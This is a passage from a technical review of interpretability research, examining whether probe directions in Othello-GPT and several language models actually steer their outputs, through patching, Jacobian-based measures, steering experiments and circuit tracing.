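| D | 0% | 99.84% |

All three intermediates failed the test. N/B^D and its rounded value depend on N and B, and B^D depends on B, but changing N or B at the D token had no effect. The output positions read only the digit position from that token. The swap included everything they could read from it, so it was a broader test than an edit along the probe directions.

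The probes could also score high on some intermediates without the model having learned to compute them, because those intermediates were almost as easy to decode from the networks before training as after.

The conclusion applies only to this route. A search for the attention connections that matter most found that information about N, B and D mostly reaches the output positions separately. A network reduced to about 20% of the candidate connections was still 93.4% accurate. Darade and Thorat do not rule out that the output positions combine the three inputs in a way that includes some of the same quantities.

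Some features of Othello-GPT have not yet been tested this way. For example, Cao and colleagues can decode which rule an illegal move breaks, but they leave causal tests to future work.

### Repairs and edits at every layer

Later layers can undo an edit. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, and the next layer flipped it back. The model stopped reversing the edit only after they repeated it at later layers. This is most likely because attention heads keep bringing in the original moves from earlier positions, which the edit leaves unchanged.

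This explains why many researchers edit several layers, but doing so makes the results harder to interpret. Repeated edits show what the model predicts when they hold the representation in place, but not how much the model relies on the representation at any one layer. Baldwin's successful single-layer edits are valuable because they persisted through the later layers without being repeated.

Edits near the output can also change the logits directly. A late probe for "A4 is empty" may align with the unembedding row for A4. Adding its direction would then raise the logit for A4 even if no component uses the board state. This may help explain why erasing discs produced fewer errors than flipping them. Leaving the last layers unedited would show how large this effect is.

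### Tuned strengths and unnatural activations

The strength of an edit is usually a free choice. Baldwin had to tune it, and the result for one feature was unclear. Baldwin trained another model on games in which each player preferred moves near one corner of the board. Probes identified the preferred corner with 99% accuracy, compared with 93% for probes on a model trained on games without such preferences. But no edit strength fully reversed the model's preference. When Baldwin used a stronger edit, the model gave all moves, legal or illegal, similar probabilities.

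This could mean that the model doesn't use the direction, or that the direction is mixed with others. The edit immediately disturbed the represented board, which suggests at least some mixing. Reporting the effect over a range of edit strengths, and the damage to unrelated predictions, would be more informative than reporting only the best setting.

Strong edits can also produce activations that never occur in normal runs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend testing a proposed world model on such activations, because a good account of how the network uses its representation should also predict how the network behaves on them. This is why Othello-GPT's correct moves on boards that no legal game can reach are convincing. But an unnatural activation may also trigger a mechanism that has no role in normal runs.

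### Pathways the model does not normally use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this danger with a tiny network. The network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs their weighted sum, with weights (0, 2, 1). The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third value, because the first has a weight of zero and the second is always zero.

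Suppose we run the network with x = 1 and patch in part of the activation from a run with x = 5. The two activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). If we patch only along the direction (1, 1, 0), the result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5. The patch seems to have transferred the input, but the third value is still the original 1. The output changed because the patch converted a difference in the first value, which the output ignores, into a change in the second, which is normally inactive.

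Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary". They trained a direction so that patching it would make the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect names. At 100%, the model no longer prefers the correct name.

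| What they patched | In one MLP layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |

Makelov and colleagues found that patching the whole MLP activation shifted the model's output slightly toward the correct name, but patching one direction within it pushed the output strongly away. When they removed the part of this direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. They consider patches to the residual stream less prone to such misleading effects, so this is less of a concern for the Othello experiments.

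In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that features can be spread over many units, including along directions that later weights ignore, so overlap with those directions is no reason to dismiss a result. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the MLP patches changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components share this task, so one that shifts the logits by almost half is still important.

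Wu and colleagues also argue that the test would reject the third hidden value in the tiny network, even though that value carries the input. They calculate that removing the ignored part of its direction lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8. But the output drops only because they don't rescale the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), to length 1. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a patch along the line this vector spans, which gives 5 again. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also gives 5 once its ignored part is removed, because this network's output depends only on the component along one line. The example therefore shows that the test can miss the problem it was designed to find, but it doesn't refute the test.

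Comparing a direction with the whole activation is more informative. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that if we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the GPT-2 example, patching the rest of the MLP activation should lower the result by about 55 percentage points.

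Tanyel and Ayvaz trace much of this excess to how researchers train the directions. For film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to make the new answer as likely as possible moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so that the direction was trained to match the effect of the real input. The learned direction in GPT-2's residual stream may have a smaller excess of the same kind, since it had a larger effect than the whole stream.

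Ordinary probe directions avoid part of this problem, because the probe is trained to predict a fact rather than change the output. In the tiny network, a regularised linear probe for x would put no weight on the inactive second value, which never varies. But it would give equal weight to the first and third values, even though the output doesn't depend on the first. Choosing α to maximise the effect on the predictions can also bring back the preference for excessive effects.

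Othello researchers could measure such an excess by copying the whole residual stream from a real game with the target board and the same player to move. If adding a probe direction changes the logits more than this copy does, the extra change is not evidence that the model relies on the board. Some target boards cannot occur in any legal game, so the comparison would have to leave them out.

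## The same test in language models

Each move in Othello-GPT has its own unembedding row, but a concept in a language model usually doesn't have one. A model can refuse a request with "cannot", "won't" or "unfortunately", and may not produce any of them until several tokens later. There is also no board to check a probe against, so the labels have to come from people or text another model wrote. A probe is also further from the output. Halfway through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, it has 16 layers after it, twice as many as Othello-GPT has in total.

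### Carrying the output back to a middle layer

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) replace the single output token with a set of tokens that express the concept. They then calculate how a small change in a middle layer would affect the total probability of that set.

Let r be a vector with one entry per token in the vocabulary, equal to 1 if the token expresses the concept and 0 if not. If p contains the model's next-token probabilities, the concept's total probability is r · p. Adding a small vector v to the activation h changes the logits by about Jv, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to h. Row t of J describes how the logit of token t responds to small changes in h. The softmax function converts the logit changes into probability changes:

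Δp ≈ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Jv

If a = Jv, the concept's total probability therefore changes by

r · Δp ≈ Σ_t p_t r_t a_t − (Σ_t p_t r_t)(Σ_t p_t a_t)

This is the covariance between r and a when we weight each token by its probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

r · Δp ≈ σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × corr_p(r, Jv)

Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity measures how much v changes the logits relative to one another, so it is zero if v raises them all equally. Because r contains only zeros and ones, responsiveness equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the concept's current probability. It is 0.5 when P is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when P is 0.0001. Alignment is positive if v favours the concept's tokens over the others and negative if it favours the others.

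Suppose the model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.2, "can" 0.3 and "the" 0.5, and only "cannot" expresses the concept, refusal. Responsiveness is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. A direction that raises only the logit of "cannot", by 1 per unit, has a capacity of 0.4 and an alignment of 1, so the probability of "cannot" rises at a rate of 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.16. A direction that raises only the logit of "can" by the same amount has a capacity of 0.46 but an alignment of −0.33, so it lowers the probability of "cannot" at a rate of 0.06.

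The direct comparison with the unembedding is a special case. At the last layer, leaving normalisation aside, the logits are W_U h, so J is simply W_U. If a single token t expresses the concept, the formula becomes

r · Δp ≈ p_t (u_t − ū) · v

where ū is the average unembedding row, weighted by the model's current probabilities. This is the dot product of the direction with a centred unembedding row, much like the ones in the Othello maps, except that the average now depends on the context. In earlier layers, the rows of J take the place of the rows of W_U.

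Like the direct comparison, the formula treats a probe's read direction as a write direction. The Jacobian also describes only the effects of small changes. A neuron far below its threshold contributes almost nothing to J, even if a larger change would make it fire. J could therefore show little effect from a fact that the model uses in combination with others, if the context is one where the others don't hold.

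### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment in four models

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They had GPT-4.1-mini complete each of 304 openings, such as "The main takeaway is", once for each concept and once neutrally. At five depths in each model, they used these texts to compute two directions per concept, a linear probe and the difference between the average activations for the concept and for neutral text.

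Their choice of output tokens is crude. A token counts as expressing a concept if it appears in the concept's training texts and never in the neutral ones. An unrelated word that appears once in a text about trust can therefore count as much as "trust" does, and a single neutral sentence containing "trust" would remove "trust" from the set. The choice of tokens affects responsiveness and alignment but not capacity, which doesn't depend on r.

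Capacity lay mostly in a small part of the space. The researchers measured the effective number of directions the output is sensitive to in a given context, which is k if k directions matter equally and the rest don't matter. The median was between 23 and 47, or about 1% of the dimensions. A formula based on capacity also accurately predicted how much the output changed when the researchers added random vectors of various strengths, so the small-change approximation works reasonably well here.

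When vectors had equal length and effects were summed over the current prediction and the next eight, probe directions had 37.6% more capacity than random directions. Difference-in-means directions had 90.4% more than random directions and 26.4% more than probe directions. (The first two figures would imply 38% for the last comparison, so the researchers probably averaged each comparison separately.) The ranking makes sense because a difference between averages resembles a pattern, while a probe is a filter that also has to cancel other features. Later layers probably respond more to the directions in which activations normally vary than to the corrections a probe needs.

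To study responsiveness, Shafran and Geva steered a model by adding a direction to its activations while it wrote, and looked at which tokens gained probability. As long as the text stayed fairly fluent, about 94.5% of the increase went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. Random directions gave the same pattern, so the context imposes this limit. The limit still leaves many options, since 2.5% of Gemma's vocabulary is about 6,400 tokens.

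The best direction for promoting a concept varied greatly with the context. For each concept, Shafran and Geva calculated the direction with the highest alignment separately in eight neutral texts. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular across contexts. In later layers they were more similar, but their cosines were below 0.2 in most of the models. When the researchers applied the best direction from one context in another, it had less than 10% of the best possible alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones.

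This is consistent with the theorem of Saurez and colleagues, which concerns a fixed linear readout. Here, the layers between h and the logits are nonlinear, and J changes with the context. Fixed directions may still be useful, because the calculation finds only the direction that fits one context most closely. A direction that is never the best fit could still work moderately well in most contexts.

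A position can have high capacity but low alignment. In one example, the researchers used the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", added the direction for green at different positions, and calculated the effect on the probability that the model answers "green". The final position had the highest capacity, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Adding the direction at "green", seven positions earlier, had 3.2 times the effect of adding it at the final position. A probe trained and tested only at the final position would not detect this earlier effect.

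The researchers then added difference-in-means directions in 16,000 passages of web text and grouped the results by whether each factor was in its top or bottom quarter. Compared with cases where all three were high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. When alignment was low, adding a concept's direction could make the concept less likely. The small-change formula is a product, so it implies that one low factor is enough to spoil the effect, and the experiment confirms this for real edits.

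Predicting where steering will work is a more demanding test. Shafran and Geva steered at only the quarter of positions with the highest predicted effect. This worked better than steering at random positions in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44.2% on average.

### Causal probes

If later layers respond to only a few directions, a probe can be restricted to those. Shafran and Geva found the 128 directions with the highest average capacity over the training texts and trained a new probe, which they call a causal probe, within the space those directions span. It could use only 3% to 4% of the dimensions, but its median accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for an ordinary probe.

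Causal probes steered the models better than ordinary probes did. Another language model scored the generated text on fluency and on how clearly it expressed the concept. The median improvement was 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. However, plain difference-in-means directions, which need no Jacobian, often performed about as well as causal probes.

For the alignment test, the small loss of accuracy matters more than the better steering. Ordinary training finds one accurate probe among many, and another that is nearly as accurate may lie almost entirely in directions that affect the output. A poor match between the ordinary probe and the output is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the concept. But a good match is also weaker evidence that the model uses the concept for a causal probe than for an ordinary one, because the researchers chose the causal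 probe's directions for their effect on the output.

### Directions that detect and directions that steer

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, which Shafran and Geva cite, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report a case where steering failed despite perfect detection. They asked Gemma 2-2B-it questions about 50 real things and 50 invented ones (for example, "What is the capital of Norlandia?"). From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe perfectly separated the invented things from the real ones, but the model still made up an answer for about 70% of the invented ones.

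Galeone and colleagues built two directions from unembedding rows. The detection direction is the average row for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" minus the average for confident ones such as "Paris". The refusal direction is the average row for words such as "cannot" minus the average for words such as "Yes". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, and stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families. They interpret this as a small but reproducible alignment, since chance would give about 0.02.

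The choice of words explains most of this figure. Both directions add the row for "I" and subtract the row for "The", but one adds the row for "It" and the other subtracts it. If all the rows were perpendicular and equally long, these shared words alone would give a cosine of 0.11. Galeone and colleagues used the same words in every model, so the overlap was the same in each. This weakens their argument that an artefact of word choice would not reappear in models with different vocabularies.

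A second detector, the difference between the average activations for invented and real things, avoids this problem and also separated the two groups perfectly. Its cosine was −0.06 with the refusal direction and 0.11 with the first detector. Adding the second detector made the model refuse less often and make up more answers. Adding the first cut made-up answers from about 70% to 40% without causing any refusals on real questions. Two directions can therefore detect the same fact equally well but have opposite effects on the answer.

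In a contrasting case, a single direction both distinguished prompts and controlled the model's behaviour. When asked for JSON, a data format that starts with a brace, the model always wrapped its answer in code-block markers. Subtracting the unembedding row for the marker from the row for the brace gave a direction that distinguished prompts that led to markers from prompts that didn't. Adding this direction in layers 20 to 25 removed the markers every time, and none of 100 random directions did so. But a direction computed from activations in the two conditions was nearly perpendicular to this one. Comparing this second direction with the unembedding would have shown almost no alignment, even though the behaviour is easy to control.

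Galeone and colleagues conclude that such a cosine can't predict whether steering will work. Results from Llama-3.2-1B support this conclusion. Its cosine was 0.20, still close to perpendicular, but it refused every question about invented things. Some information about whether a thing is real must reach its output by a route the cosine doesn't capture.

They also tried to combine the two directions by rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On new questions, this raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. They did not test the unrotated direction on the same questions. In a smaller trial, it had done about as well as the rotated one (85% against 90% of 20 questions), so the rotation may have contributed little to the improvement.

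### Reading a direction as a list of words

A common way to interpret a direction in a language model is to multiply it by the unembedding matrix and list the highest-scoring tokens. This is the logit lens applied to a direction instead of an activation. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, used it on vectors that appeared during fine-tuning. They trained Gemma 3 12B to choose the safe option in various scenarios, updating only a small add-on to one layer. After training, the add-on added nearly the same vector whatever the input.

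The top ten tokens for this vector include "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and "reductions", words for reduction in Chinese, Kannada and Russian, and one unrelated word, "clarinet". The scores are 0.07 to 0.08. If these are cosines, as the paper's summary suggests, they are barely above chance, because the highest of about 260,000 random cosines in the model's 3,840 dimensions would average about 0.07. The evidence therefore comes from the meanings of the words, since a random list would not contain so many related ones.

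Within this task, the share of relevant words in the list roughly tracked how well the add-on worked, with both falling across layers 20 to 29. In other tasks, the lists didn't indicate whether vectors worked. Wang and colleagues also trained the model on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, or on distances from an unnamed city, after which it could describe the function or name the city. Vectors could produce these abilities too, but their word lists made no sense. Vectors from different training runs for the same function also had low cosine similarity with one another, so there was no single direction for the unembedding to match.

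Even a readable list can be hard to interpret. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), a vector trained to improve mathematical reasoning aligned with programming terms at layer 2 and with words about checking results at layer 17. The paper suggests the model draws on similarities between programming and mathematics, but at layer 2 a vector's match with the unembedding may have little to do with its effect. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) likewise warns that such lists do not measure how token probabilities change while the model writes.

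When the answer is a single token, the unembedding is a good predictor of how well steering works. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measured how often the logit lens ranks the right answer first at each layer, then steered with difference-in-means vectors. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the best logit-lens accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. The lens ranked the right continent first about 70% of the time, and steering raised the probability of the target continent by 0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B. The lens almost always failed to identify whether a number is odd or even, and steering failed on that concept too.

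The vector's own score for the target token, the measure closest to the cosine test, was a slightly weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.84. The layer also mattered. For sequences such as the days of the week in Gemma-2-2B, a small trained network recovered the next item over 90% of the time at layer 5, but the logit lens never recovered it before layer 18, and steering at layer 13 had no effect.

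These correlations depend on comparing similar tasks. When Billa compared five families of tasks with different formats and numbers of answers, the correlation was only 0.18. Later layers also tend to have both higher lens accuracy and stronger steering, and controlling for depth reduced the correlation across layers from 0.78 to 0.51.

Billa's results are compatible with those of Galeone and colleagues. A direction for a one-token answer has an obvious row of the unembedding matrix to match, whereas a refusal can begin in many ways. Billa's claim that vectors need to align with the output also covers only difference-in-means vectors. Wang and colleagues studied vectors trained on the task itself, so those vectors could act through the layers between them and the output.

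### Circuits behind probes and circuits behind outputs

A different approach is to trace which units raise a probe's score and which raise the logit of the model's next token, then compare the two. Researchers normally trace only the logit. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces both, using cross-layer transcoders, which work like Zhang's transcoders except that each unit can contribute to several later layers.

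They used difference-in-means probes for toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and reasoning (questions that need several steps instead of recall). For 50 prompts per concept, they removed the units that appeared only in the probe's circuit, only in the output's circuit, or in both. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B, as the change in the probe's score and the share of prompts for which the top next token changed.

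| Concept | Original score | Probe-only units removed | Output-only units removed | Shared units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | −61.2; 0% | −0.7; 100% | −66.0; 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −40.4; 0% | +0.4; 100% | −27.7; 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | +5.1; 0% | +0.5; 92% | +10.2; 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | −12.0; 25% | −0.03; 100% | −38.9; 67% |

The separation is clear for toxicity and sentiment. Removing the probe-only units greatly lowered the probe score but never changed the next token, while removing the output-only units always changed the token and hardly affected the score. The reasoning probe had a negative score on the test prompts, so its increase of 5.1 is a fairly small move towards zero. Truthfulness is the main exception. Removing its probe-only units changed the token for a quarter of the prompts, and most of its score depended on units that also contribute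 to the output.

The results for Llama-3.2-1B are less convincing. Removing output-only units changed the token every time, and removing probe-only units never did, but the effects on the probe were erratic. The sentiment score went from −0.47 to +2.40, much further from zero, although Palit and colleagues describe this as the expected reduction. The truthfulness probe was only 55.2% accurate, barely better than chance, and removing its 11 probe-only units had almost no effect on its score.

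Palit and colleagues conclude that the model represents concepts and generates text through separable mechanisms. That conclusion is too strong, because their method partly guarantees the separation. It assigns units that strongly affect the next token to the output circuit, so the probe-only group consists of units already known to have little effect on that token. Removing the shared units is a better test of whether the mechanisms overlap. In Gemma, this changed every probe's score substantially and changed 17% to 67% of the tokens. The output-only groups were also about two to four times as large as the probe-only groups, and the tables include no comparison with removing the same number of random units.

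The experiment shows that much of what determines a probe's score can be irrelevant to the next token, though the model may still use it later. For example, detecting that a quotation is toxic might not change the next word a model produces, but could change its response a few words later. Shafran and Geva's measure can add up effects over later positions, so applying it to these probe directions would help distinguish information the model uses later from information it doesn't use at all.
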